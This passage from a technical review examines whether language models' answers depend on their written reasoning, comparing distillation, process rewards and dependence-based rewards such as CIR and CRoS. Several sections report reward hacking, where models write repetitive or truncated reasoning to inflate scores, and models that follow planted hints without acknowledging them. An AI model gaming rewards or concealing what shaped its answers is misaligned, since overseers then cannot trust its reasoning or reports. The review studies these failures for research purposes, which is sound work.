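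The average correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.34 for its six distillations, and 0.53 for comparison models with the same architectures as the distillations but ordinary instruction tuning. Hu and colleagues conclude that the distilled models copied the length of R1's reasoning without learning when longer reasoning is useful.

They also report that distillation multiplies length by about 2.44, whatever the difficulty. This can't be true of individual problems, because multiplying every length by the same number only adds a constant to its logarithm, so the correlation would have stayed at 0.53. The factor comes from comparing tokens per correct answer across whole models, with only six pairs, and it doesn't describe what a student does on a given problem.

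The lower correlation has other possible causes. Hu and colleagues always took the most likely next token, which, as in Jia and Mu's test, may have made the distilled models repeat themselves. The comparison models were also not always the ones DeepSeek had started from; at 7 billion parameters, for example, DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not the instruction-tuned version. The conclusion that this sensitivity to difficulty comes from reinforcement learning is also doubtful, because DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.56 without R1's reasoning training.

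Students do adjust the length of their reasoning when problems vary more widely in difficulty. The model that Li and colleagues trained on QwQ's responses wrote an average of 3,972 tokens on MATH-500, 8,616 on olympiad problems and 15,902 on the 2024 AIME. Hu and colleagues used much easier problems, and the distilled models solved 98% of the arithmetic ones. In *Cognitive Flow*, Matos, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira (2025) labelled each step of the reasoning of R1 and three distillations by type, such as calculation or conclusion, and compared how the models moved from one type to the next. They too found the largest differences on easy problems, though the students could reproduce R1's style under some conditions.

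Such an adjustment may not carry over to problems unlike those in training. The length of a maze model's log had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the length of A*'s log on mazes like those in training, but only 0.02 on mazes of another kind.

The students may still rely on part of their reasoning, even if they write more of it than they need.

### Why distilled models change their answers more often

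In tests by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, reasoning changed distilled models' first answers in 65% of cases, far more often than in other models. This is the strongest sign that distilled models use their reasoning. The researchers suggest that R1's texts may have taught these models procedures that apply to many kinds of question, and that without training on human preferences, the models had less pressure to write reasoning that merely pleases people.

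The distilled models' first guesses were weaker, most obviously on the common-sense questions, which explains at least part of the difference. We would expect this because every training example puts reasoning before the answer, so the student may lose the ability to answer directly. It then depends on having some reasoning in place, but this dependence comes partly from training and doesn't mean that the question required any reasoning.

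Tests that replace the reasoning after the model has written it are less sensitive to a poor first guess. Fu and colleagues found that random reasoning lowered the accuracy of both distilled and RLVR-trained models. On MATH-500, He and colleagues found that filler lowered the accuracy of three R1 distillations about as much as it lowered Qwen3-32B's. The large gap between distilled models and the others disappears on problems hard enough to need written work.

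## Rewarding the steps compared with rewarding the answer

Distillation trains a model on good reasoning but doesn't check the reasoning the model then writes. With process reward, the model attempts a problem, a person or program scores each step, and training favours attempts whose steps score well. This addresses a weakness of outcome reward, which gives a bad derivation full reward as long as the answer is right. Researchers have collected much less evidence about whether process reward also makes the answer depend on the derivation.

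### Where step scores come from

The most direct source of step labels is people. Annotators for Uesato and colleagues marked the first step that stated something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Their 1,560 annotated solutions gave 9,856 step labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Their annotators could also label a step neutral, for instance if it was valid but a poor suggestion.

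The labels are used to train a process reward model, a language model that reads a problem and a solution and predicts after each step whether that step is correct. Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that each step is correct. Three steps with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 give a score of 0.17, so one doubtful step can give the whole solution a low score.

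Human labels are expensive, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists two common substitutes. Another model can judge the steps, or a model can finish the solution several times from each step, with the step scored by the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step scores 0.75. For written proofs, *LeanPRM* (2026) bases the step labels on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

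*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that scores from continuations estimate the chance of future success, as a value model does, rather than whether a step is correct. A wrong step can score high because the model corrects itself afterwards, and a right step can score low because the model fails later, as *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) illustrates.

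Neither human labels nor success rates from continuations measure whether the answer causally depends on a step. A human label records only whether the step is correct. Continuations come closer because they show what happens after the step, but a success rate of 0.75 is little evidence that the step had an effect if the rate was already 0.75 before it. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method, GRPO-VPS, that tracks the model's own probability of the correct answer at each step boundary, in effect using early answering as a training signal.

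According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), reward models often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. This is partly because even wrong solutions contain many correct steps before the first error, so correct labels can dominate the training data. Garcia suspects that reward models may also credit a step for agreeing with the stated answer rather than for contributing to it.

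### One solution under both rewards

Uesato and colleagues give an example of a model trained only on final answers that reached the right answer despite a wrong step. The model had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. It correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the correct answer, 12.

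A simple way to combine the two kinds of reward, which *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes as an earlier method, is

reward = λ × (average step score) + (1 − λ) × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0)

This is outcome reward when λ = 0 and pure process reward when λ = 1. Suppose GRPO samples the mask solution and three invented ones, and every step from the first mistake onward is labelled wrong. The table gives the resulting advantages.

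| Response | Step scores | Answer | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | 1, 1 | 12 | +1 | +1.26 | +1.41 |
| "2 days in a day" | 1, 0 | 12 | +1 | +0.63 | 0 |
| Adds 6 + 2 | 1, 0 | 8 | −1 | −0.63 | 0 |
| Adds 3 + 2, then doubles | 0, 0 | 10 | −1 | −1.26 | −1.41 |

Outcome reward gives the flawed solution and the sound one the same score. The mixed reward reinforces the flawed solution half as much, and pure process reward gives it the same score as the response that answers 8.

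Each response still receives a single score here, so training reinforces or discourages its good and bad steps together. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns rewards to the tokens of each sentence. If the answer is wrong, every token gets −1. If it is right, the answer gets +1 and each sentence of the reasoning gets +1 or −1 according to its own score. Under this rule, training would reinforce the mask solution's first sentence and its answer, and discourage the sentence about days.

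None of these rewards measures whether the model got its answer from the written multiplication. In the mask solution it may well have, since the second step's arithmetic is right and only its wording is wrong.

### Wrong answers and wrong reasoning

Uesato and colleagues carried out the first thorough comparison of the two approaches, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K. They reported two error rates. The answer error is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. The reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. People estimated it by checking 200 correctly answered problems for each model.

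Some of their models learned from GSM8K's human-written solutions, while others saw only five worked examples in the prompt. For reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled 96 solutions per problem and trained the model on selected ones. With final-answer reward, they selected solutions with the right answer. In another version, they selected the solution rated highest by an outcome-supervised reward model, which learns to predict after each step whether the final answer will be right. With the process reward model, they instead sampled 96 candidates for each step, kept the best and continued from there.

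At test time, the answer came either from a majority vote over 96 solutions or from a vote weighted by a reward model.

| Starting point | Reinforcement learning | Vote | Reasoning error (%) | Answer error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | final answer | majority | 19.8 | 23.5 |
| Human solutions | none | majority | 11.4 | 22.3 |
| Human solutions | final answer | majority | 12.1 | 20.2 |
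| Five examples | final answer | outcome model | 12.4 | 16.6 |
| Five examples | outcome model | outcome model | 5.5 | 13.8 |
| Human solutions | final answer | outcome model | 3.7 | 14.2 |
| Human solutions | outcome model | outcome model | 3.4 | 12.7 |
| Human solutions | process model | process model | 3.8 | 12.9 |

The models in the first two rows gave almost the same number of wrong answers, but the one trained on final answers reached right answers through wrong steps far more often. Uesato and colleagues conclude that a low reasoning error requires feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitates such feedback.

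In the last three rows, the models had learned from human solutions and a reward model weighted the vote. Their reasoning error was practically the same whether training rewarded the final answer, the outcome model's score or the process model's score. The differences are much smaller than the uncertainty, since the 3.8% for the process model would be 0.5% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 7.1% if one rater was enough. Elsewhere in the table, the outcome model's scores made a large difference. For the model that had learned from human solutions and then trained on final answers, the reasoning error fell from 12.1% to 3.7% when the outcome model weighted the vote. For models that started from five examples, it fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when the outcome model supplied the training reward as well as weighting the vote. Human solutions also helped. With final-answer reward and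 a majority vote, the reasoning error was 12.1% with them and 19.8% without.

The outcome model apparently succeeded because recognizing a wrong step was easier for it than working out the answer. Its training labels concerned only the final answer, yet its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with final-answer labels only 77% of the time. The model that Fan and colleagues trained on verdicts alone later learned to check steps in a similar way. Uesato and colleagues warn that their result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers, and that written reasoning need not represent the model's internal reasoning. They did not test whether the answers depended on the written reasoning.

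### Better graders

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, based on GPT-4, and the harder MATH benchmark. They sampled many solutions to each problem, selected the one a reward model scored highest and checked its final answer. With their process reward model, the selected answer was right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. Its advantage over the outcome reward model grew with the number of solutions sampled. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, selecting with the process reward model gave the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

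These two reward models were trained on different data. The annotators had mostly seen convincing solutions with wrong answers, because those were most likely to expose the process model's mistakes. The researchers therefore ran a second comparison, in which the large process model replaced the annotators and labelled identical sets of solutions for smaller reward models. Step labels again worked best. Labels for whole solutions worked better when they came from the large process model than from checking the final answer, because the process model could reject a solution that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

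The researchers showed that step labels produce a better grader. The study is often cited in favour of process reward, but they deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. They left it to later work to study how a model's reasoning changes when it trains against that grader.

### Accuracy without better reasoning

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO and varied only the reward. For their process reward, a program rather than a learned model compares each of the model's calculations with those in the reference solution. The reward is the share of the model's steps that match, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

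| Weight on steps (λ) | Accuracy (%) | Valid reasoning, of 45 questions | Deviation from reference length (steps) | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7 | 22% | 6.5 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 61.1 | 60% | 3.5 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 57.4 | | | |
| 0.1 | 49.3 | | | |
| 0 | 53.8 | 40% | 3.6 | 77% |

Pure process reward led to the highest accuracy, ten points above outcome reward. But in the study's figures, the model trained this way had the least valid reasoning, the longest detours and the lowest share of matching steps, even though its reward was based on that share. Its solutions often repeated steps or contradicted themselves. These results conflict with the abstract, which reports that its reasoning had more valid steps and stayed closer to the reference length.

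The validity figures of 22% and 40% represent 10 and 18 valid solutions out of 45, and each reward had only one training run. The two rewards also overlap, because the last step of a GSM8K solution normally produces the final answer, so rewarding matching steps partly rewards the right answer. Still, the results are a reason not to infer good reasoning from good accuracy, even when training rewarded the reasoning.

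### Correct steps that add nothing

A model trained against a learned grader can also learn to raise its score without becoming more accurate. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) added the average score from a process reward model to the outcome reward. The language model learned to write long, repetitive solutions that raised its average step score, and it ended up less accurate than when trained on the outcome reward alone.

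Their alternative, PROF, uses the step scores only to select training samples. The model writes more responses than training will use, and PROF separates those with right answers from those with wrong ones and keeps a balanced number of each. Among the right ones, it keeps those with the highest average step score. Among the wrong ones, it discards either a random selection or those with the highest-scoring steps. GRPO then trains on the remaining responses with the ordinary outcome reward, so the model can't get more reward for a response by writing steps that score well. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

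| Starting model | Outcome reward | Step scores added to reward | PROF, wrong answers dropped at random | PROF, wrong answers dropped by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

PROF improved the reasoning less than the motivation for the method suggests. Before training, Claude found a flaw in 26% of the 7-billion-parameter model's correct responses. After training, it found flaws in 8% of correct test responses from the model trained with outcome reward and 6% from the one trained with PROF. The samples differ, but outcome reward alone seems to have removed most of the flawed reasoning, as the theorem by Wen and colleagues would predict.

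Ye and colleagues also let the models continue from each step of a correct solution and found that continuations succeeded more often after PROF, by 9% to 37% depending on the benchmark. They take this as a sign of better steps, but it isn't evidence that the models rely more on those steps. If continuations already succeed from the first step, the later ones may be unnecessary.

Nie and colleagues describe the problem of useless steps most directly. They trained small reasoning models to answer questions about a passage and rewarded each sentence that the passage supported. The models began to write sentences that were correct and earned a high reward but, in the researchers' words, "do not contribute to the actual reasoning process". The researchers then added a penalty for sentences that closely resemble an earlier one. Removing this penalty lowered the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter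 R1 distillation only from 62.3% to 61.1%, so the extra sentences did little harm to accuracy.

The complete method did improve the text. Among correct answers by the same model, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. Among the sentences that mattered most to the answer, it fell from 19.3% to 5.0%. The researchers used step-by-step ablation to select these sentences for checking, but did not report whether training made the answer depend on them more.

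### Answers without a derivation

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether a model's answer relies on its reasoning. They use "miracle step" to mean a correct result that appears without a valid derivation. In one example, a model had to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. It tried two pairs, found that both failed, and then wrote down the right pair without explaining where it came from.

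To test whether the model could have recalled such answers without reasoning, the researchers made it answer directly and checked its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems solved through other kinds of flawed reasoning. This fits the idea that the model recalls an answer and inserts it when its derivation fails. But 64 is a lot of guesses, and the model wouldn't necessarily have chosen the right answer just because it was on the list.

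The researchers then trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, rewarding one for its final answer and the other for its whole solution. For the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a smaller model learned to score solutions against it from 0 to 10. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems with at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the model wrote out more steps.

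Gemini also judged the results, although comparing its judgments with those of human experts showed no preference for the new method. More importantly for the question of reliance, the researchers report the test without reasoning only for the model trained with outcome reward. A model can avoid miracle steps by deriving its answers or by writing a derivation to fit an answer it recalls, and counting miracle steps doesn't distinguish the two. The higher accuracy suggests that at least part of the improvement came from real derivation.

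### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

A reward can also address the link between the reasoning and the answer. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions from a set of documents, cite their sources and decline if the documents didn't contain the answer. The rewards depended on the response and its format, not on the content of the reasoning.

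Some models reached an answer in their reasoning and then declined to give it. One model was asked who has scored the most goals in world football. In its reasoning, it concluded that the answer was Josef Bican, with 805 goals, and named the sources, but it then responded that it couldn't find an answer in the search results.

The researchers therefore added an entailment reward. It uses a separate model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, to score how well the reasoning supports the decision to answer or decline. In tests with two models and three sets of questions, this reward increased the share of responses whose reasoning supported the decision, on average by 8%. But the overall score for correctness, citations and appropriate refusals fell in five of the six cases, by an average of 1.2%.

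*Beyond Correctness* (2025), which shares its main title with the PROF study and has a similar aim, found that rewarding reasoning for being supported by the documents worked more reliably than rewarding it for entailing the answer. But when training included the document-support reward from the start, the model learned to exploit it and ended up less accurate.

Checking entailment can show that a model didn't rely on its reasoning, but not that it did. When a model names Bican in its reasoning and then declines to answer, its conclusion evidently didn't determine its response. But when the two agree, the model may have chosen its answer first and written reasoning to match, as models sometimes did when Cox and colleagues pushed them toward an answer. Such a model would still receive the full entailment reward. Because the reward and the measurement both used entailment, the 8% gain mainly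 shows that training improved entailment.

### Do better steps mean more reliance?

Better steps don't by themselves show that a model relies on them more. In the Huhulian problem, models A and B wrote the same correct derivation, but only model A used it. Any process reward based on the text would be the same for both.

If every response in a GRPO group contains only correct steps, the process part of the reward adds the same amount to each response, and subtracting the group average removes it. With a mixed reward, the advantages are then the same as under outcome reward, and with pure process reward they are all zero. Scoring the correctness of steps can therefore affect the model's reliance on its reasoning only by changing what it writes.

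Process reward could make a model's reasoning change its answer in a helpful way. A model that can't solve a problem in one pass may find the last step easy once it has written out the earlier ones. Outcome reward often fails to teach a weak model those earlier steps, whereas process reward credits them immediately. For example, in the experiments by Lu and colleagues, a reward for each correct sum might have kept the smallest model writing out its sums until this worked better than answering directly.

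The best support for this argument comes from Yu and colleagues, whose model ended with a much higher CIR when it imitated a few expert solutions before training with outcome reward. Uesato and colleagues would count this imitation as process supervision. But nobody scored the model's own steps, so the result may not carry over to process reward.

The argument is also weak when a model can already answer directly. On such questions, outcome reward often lets the reasoning shrink to almost nothing, as happened when Yu and colleagues trained a model to manipulate matrices. A process reward would probably restore the missing steps. SR would then rise because readers could check the answer from the text, but CIR might stay near zero because the model still wouldn't need those steps to reach its answer.

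No published experiment appears to have trained the same language model with each kind of reward and compared the results using early-answer or answer-flip tests. The closest is *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026), which studies small models that answer questions about videos and cite the relevant part of the picture. Starting from the same model, some runs used ordinary GRPO and others added process rewards, including one for steps whose removal lowered the probability that a fixed copy of the starting model assigned to the right answer. The process rewards improved the overlap between cited and correct regions by 0.017, but two runs of ordinary GRPO with different random seeds differed by 0.015. The paper therefore reports no consistent effect, though with only two or three runs of 1,000 training steps each, it can't rule out a small one.

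## Rewarding the answer's dependence on the reasoning

Step scores depend only on the text, so they can't show whether a model took its answer from its derivation. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure dependence itself during training and reward it. The basic formula is

reward = outcome reward + weight × dependence score

For each sampled response, a program alters the reasoning and records how strongly the answer, or its probability, changes.

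With GRPO, even a small difference in the dependence score can steer training. If all four responses to an easy question are right, outcome reward alone gives each an advantage of 0. Now suppose two of the responses have a CIR of 0.28, the other two have a CIR of 0, and the weight is 1. The rewards are then 1.28, 1.28, 1 and 1, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages would be the same if the CIR values differed by only 0.01. On questions that a model already answers reliably, only the dependence score makes the rewards differ, so it matters a great deal whether the model can raise that score without using its reasoning.

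### CIR and SR as rewards

Yu and colleagues, who introduced CIR and SR as measurements, also added each to the outcome reward for Qwen2.5 models. To save computation, they calculated CIR at every tenth of the text instead of every token. SR required GPT-4o-mini to answer twice for each response during training, so they sampled four responses per question instead of eight. A weight of 1 worked best for both.

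Each reward raised its own score and generally the other, while final accuracy stayed close to that of outcome reward alone. We expect a model to improve on the score it trains on, so the rise in the other score is better evidence. Three more runs with a CIR reward at a weight of 0.8 also ended near the baseline's accuracy, although the baseline learned faster at first. On tasks where the model started with almost no right answers, neither reward reliably helped it find them.

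A model could raise its SR just by repeating the question in its reasoning, since the verifier would then have the question both times. So Yu and colleagues also calculated a stricter score, SR−, after removing any paraphrase of the question from the reasoning. SR− rose too, so copying doesn't explain the whole gain.

Their sample responses are mixed. On a matrix task, the model trained with the CIR reward wrote out the grid after each operation, while the model trained on outcomes listed only the operations. But when asked for the fewest swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate, the CIR-trained model filled two lists with unexplained three-digit numbers and gave 557 as the answer. Such a text could have a high CIR, because nothing before the last line makes 557 likely.

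The scores also applied to wrong answers, so with a weight of 1, a wrong answer whose reasoning passed the SR check received the same reward as a right answer whose reasoning failed it.

In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a clearer conflict between accuracy and a reward related to SR. They cut a model's reasoning at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, had three "listener" models continue from each cut, and added one to the reward whenever a listener reached the original model's answer. Training on this reward alone lowered average accuracy by 3.2 points for Qwen3-14B and 2.2 for Phi-4.

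Adding a reward for right answers didn't solve the problem, perhaps because agreement could earn up to nine points and a right answer only three. A wrong answer that every listener reached would score nine, more than the six for a right answer that listeners reached a third of the time. The researchers got better results by training correctness separately, with supervised learning on the answer tokens. Qwen3's accuracy then rose by 1.8 percentage points on average, and the model acknowledged hints 2.5 percentage points more often.

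### Scrambling the steps

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from CIR's, object in *CRoS* that cutting the reasoning or planting an error in it also changes the information it contains. The answer may change because information is missing or wrong, not because the model was following the reasoning. Their method, Causality Reward on Scrambled CoTs, keeps every step and changes only the order.

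A program treats each line as a step and draws two random orders that differ enough from the original. It measures the difference with Kendall's τ, the number of pairs of steps still in their original order minus the number in reverse order, divided by the number of all pairs. If four steps appear in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, three pairs have kept their order and three have not, so τ is 0. The program accepts orders with a τ of at most 0.3 and leaves out texts with fewer than four steps. The score of a response is then

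F = ℓ(original text) − average of ℓ(scrambled texts)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the response's own answer, given the question and the text. These probabilities come from a copy of the model that the researchers froze before training. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after the original text and 0.6 after both scrambled versions, F is ln 0.9 − ln 0.6, or about 0.41.

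Because the size of F varies widely between questions, the method ranks the right responses to each question and turns the ranks into a bonus:

bonus = λ × (2 × (rank − 1)/(n − 1) − 1)

Here n is the number of right responses, rank 1 has the lowest F, and λ is 0.3. Five right responses would get bonuses of −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Wrong responses get no bonus, and any response in the correct format gets another 0.2. The lowest-ranked right response still gets 0.7 more than a wrong one in the same format, but if λ were 1, it would get no more than the wrong one.

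The ranking was essential. Accuracy on new tasks, averaged over five levels of difficulty, was 38.0% with outcome reward, 41.3% with CRoS and 39.8% with CRoS at a λ of 1. Adding the raw value of F at that same weight instead gave 34.5%.

### The comparison

Yu, Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, a small Google model, on two kinds of puzzle. One is about relations among siblings, friends and colleagues. In the other, Survo, the model fills in a grid of numbers so that the rows and columns add up to given sums. The researchers then tested the model on new problems of both kinds and on five kinds of logic puzzle and game it hadn't trained on, all chosen because reasoning helps with them.

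Each rival score was a bonus for right answers, with a weight of 1. The early-answering score is the share of five points at which cutting off the reasoning changes the model's answer. The inserted-mistakes score is the share of five inserted mistakes that change the answer. The table shows percent accuracy at the standard difficulty and the average reasoning length.

| Added to outcome reward | Trained tasks | New tasks, 100 questions each | New tasks, 500 questions each | Tokens |
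|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 2.0 | 37.0 | 35.9 | 1,331 |
| Nothing | 34.5 | 41.8 | 43.6 | 1,890 |
| Early answering | 33.0 | 34.2 | 34.3 | 350 |
| CIR | 32.5 | 34.2 | 35.4 | 316 |
| Inserted mistakes | 34.5 | 43.0 | 41.9 | 754 |
| SR | 31.0 | 43.8 | 40.6 | |
| CRoS | 34.5 | 46.8 | 44.9 | 1,762 |

CRoS's headline result is 46.8%, five points above outcome reward. The lead shrank to 1.3 points in a test with five times as many questions, about the size of the sampling error. Over all five levels of difficulty in the larger test, CRoS led by 40.2% to 38.5%. That gap is too large for the choice of questions to explain, but another training run might have given a different result, and the published tables don't include the variation across repeated runs. CRoS had a similar lead with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, 53.6% to 50.6%.

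The two truncation rewards did much worse than outcome reward in both tests and even fell below the untrained model.

### How models game truncation rewards

Early answering and CIR both give a high score when the answer is hard to predict from only part of the reasoning. A model can get a high score by working the answer out step by step, but it can do so more easily by leaving out the lines that would reveal the answer early, or by stopping as soon as the answer appears.

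Suppose a model reaches the right answer just before the middle of its reasoning and spends the rest checking it. Cutting the reasoning off at 0%, 20% or 40% changes the final answer, while cutting it off at 60% or 80% does not, so the early-answering score is 0.6. If the model drops the check and states the answer only in its last line, the score can rise to 1. Under CIR, too, a late jump in the answer's probability scores higher than an early one of the same size.

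The models trained with the early-answering and CIR rewards wrote about a sixth as much as the model trained on outcome reward alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 41% and 31% of their steps informative, respectively, compared with 52% for outcome reward and 54% for CRoS. Only 27% and 30% of their texts explicitly derived the answer, compared with 74% for CRoS.

Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that these models learned to guess more, since a guess is likely to change wherever one cuts the text. This explanation fits the early-answering score, which counts changed answers, better than it fits CIR, because CIR is 0 if the final answer has a probability of 0.2 at every cut and at the end. Guessing also can't explain the results on the trained tasks, where accuracy was at most two points lower than with outcome reward. The short texts were apparently enough for familiar problems but not for new ones.

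Length alone doesn't explain the damage either. Adding SR to the CIR reward brought the average length back up to 1,376 tokens but raised accuracy on new tasks only from 34.2% to 38.2%.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found another way for a truncation reward to go wrong. They trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up at a given moment in a group conversation. The reward was

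reward = (1 if the decision is right, otherwise 0) × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

where dep is 1 if the decision after the complete reasoning differs from the decision after a truncated version. Training with this bonus didn't make decisions more dependent on the reasoning.

Cutting off part of the reasoning changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Without any reasoning, the untrained model chose to speak at almost every moment, and disrupting its reasoning pushed it toward the same behavior. This suggests that a model can earn the bonus by depending on the presence of normal-looking reasoning, whatever it contains. Across training runs with three random seeds, the results varied more between runs with the same reward than between the two rewards, which is a reason for caution about small differences in the CRoS study too.

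### Rewarding a model for following errors

The reward for inserted mistakes has a simpler flaw. A frozen copy of the starting model inserts a wrong conclusion into the reasoning, and the model in training continues from there. If it writes "wait, that should be 24%" and corrects the mistake, its answer stays the same and it gets no bonus, but if it continues with the wrong figure, it gets the bonus. In the terms of Jia and Mu's experiment, this rewards error propagation but not self-correction or silent bypass.

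The trained model accordingly used words such as "wait" and "actually" in 12% of its texts, compared with 18% under outcome reward. On Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%, compared with 74% under CRoS.

Accuracy on new tasks nevertheless stayed close to that of outcome reward, slightly higher in the smaller test and slightly lower in the larger one. This is less surprising given Kang and colleagues' finding that reasoning models seldom correct a wrong answer by reflecting on it. The loss could still matter when errors enter the text from outside, such as from a faulty search result.

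### What the scrambling score measures

CRoS avoids the collapse in length, but its score, F, doesn't directly measure whether the trained model uses its reasoning, because the frozen copy does the scoring. If models A and B write the same derivation and answer, they get the same F, even if only model A took its answer from the derivation. Like SR, F measures what a fixed reader can do with a text.

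The frozen copy does have an advantage because, as He and colleagues point out, a drop in accuracy after a shuffle may come from either the text or the model that reads it. If the model in training scored itself, it could raise F by becoming worse at reading unusual text. With a frozen reader, it can raise F only by changing what it writes.

It is also unclear why order should matter to a reader. In He and colleagues' tests, shuffling the sentences of a finished text hardly changed accuracy, because the text still contained the stated answer. The two results don't contradict each other, since F depends on confidence as well as on whether the answer changes. If the answer's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the model will almost always give the same answer, but F is 0.10. The ranking then spreads such small differences across the full range of the bonus. When all eight responses in a group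 are right, the one with the highest F gets an advantage of +1.53 and the one with the lowest gets −1.53, however close their scores are.

F is likely to be high for a text that considers several answers. If a model tries 10, rejects it and settles on 12, a reader of the scrambled lines sees both numbers and may not know which one the model chose. If the text mentions only 12, scrambling does little to obscure the answer. F may also be high when the answer is in the last line, because scrambling usually moves it, and Garcia found that models give the last line great weight. Rewarding F would therefore encourage a model to explore and then state a conclusion, which fits the behaviour of the CRoS-trained model. But a model could also write a well-ordered text of this kind around an answer it already had.

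Yu, Chen and colleagues support their CRoS score with one experiment, in which they inserted a sentence that gives away the answer at different points in the reasoning. Depending on the position, the early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 and the mistake score from 0.36 to 0.54, while the CRoS score stayed between 0.07 and 0.12. They regard the variation in the other two scores as a fault, but if the answer appears in the first line, the model no longer needs the rest of the reasoning, so a measure of reliance on the rest should fall. The consistently low CRoS score may just mean that order hardly matters once the text states the answer.

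The study reports accuracy, the quality of the reasoning and the acknowledgement of hints, but not whether the CRoS-trained model's answers change more often than the outcome-trained model's when someone alters their reasoning. The gain in quality is also small for single responses. A language model judged both the reasoning and the answer correct in 19.4% of the CRoS-trained model's responses and 18.8% of the outcome-trained model's.

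### More admissions, but also more hints followed

CRoS had its largest effect on how often the model acknowledged hints that had changed its answer. The researchers added hints pointing to wrong answers and looked at questions where the hint switched the model from the right answer to the hinted one. The CRoS-trained model acknowledged the hint in 34.0% of these cases, compared with 18.8% after training with outcome reward and 20.2% before training. Under a stricter rule, which required the text to name the hint or its source, the rates were 26.0% for CRoS and 13.3% for outcome reward.

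One problem was to find the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips. The CRoS-trained model correctly calculated 0.234375, noted that the supplied metadata gave 0.24609375, and changed its answer to match. The model trained with inserted mistakes wrote the same multiplication but put the number from the metadata after the equals sign.

CRoS also made the model follow hints more often. Its sycophancy rate, averaged over the four kinds of hint, was 21.8%, compared with 13.9% after outcome reward and 10.6% before training. Multiplying these rates by the share of unacknowledged hints suggests that the model followed a hint without acknowledging it roughly 14% of the time after CRoS, 11% after outcome reward and 8% before training. A reader of the CRoS-trained model's reasoning would see more hints acknowledged, but might also see more answers influenced by hints the reasoning doesn't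 mention. The model also declined fewer unanswerable questions.

Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its reasoning is more likely to mention what influenced it, but the two don't always rise together. Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B, which acknowledged hints in 89.4% of switched answers, with a 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation, which did so in 54.3%. When they blocked each model's answer from drawing on its reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answers shifted less than the R1 distillation's. They conclude that this measure is unreliable, but the result could also mean that the model that disclosed more relied less on its reasoning.

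### Swapping reasoning between responses

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, use texts the model has already written instead of damaging one. GRPO samples several responses to each question anyway, so they check how likely each answer is after its own reasoning and after the reasoning from the other responses:

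score = log p(answer | own reasoning) − log (average of p(answer | reasoning) over the group)

They divide this by the answer's length, cap it and add it to the task reward. Suppose a short answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three other samples of reasoning. The average is 0.35, and the score before dividing is ln(0.8/0.35), or 0.83. If all four samples lead to the same answer, swapping them barely changes its probability and the score is about 0, even if each answer depended completely on its reasoning. The score is therefore of little use on questions that a model reliably gets right, and more informative when outputs vary, as they do in programming.

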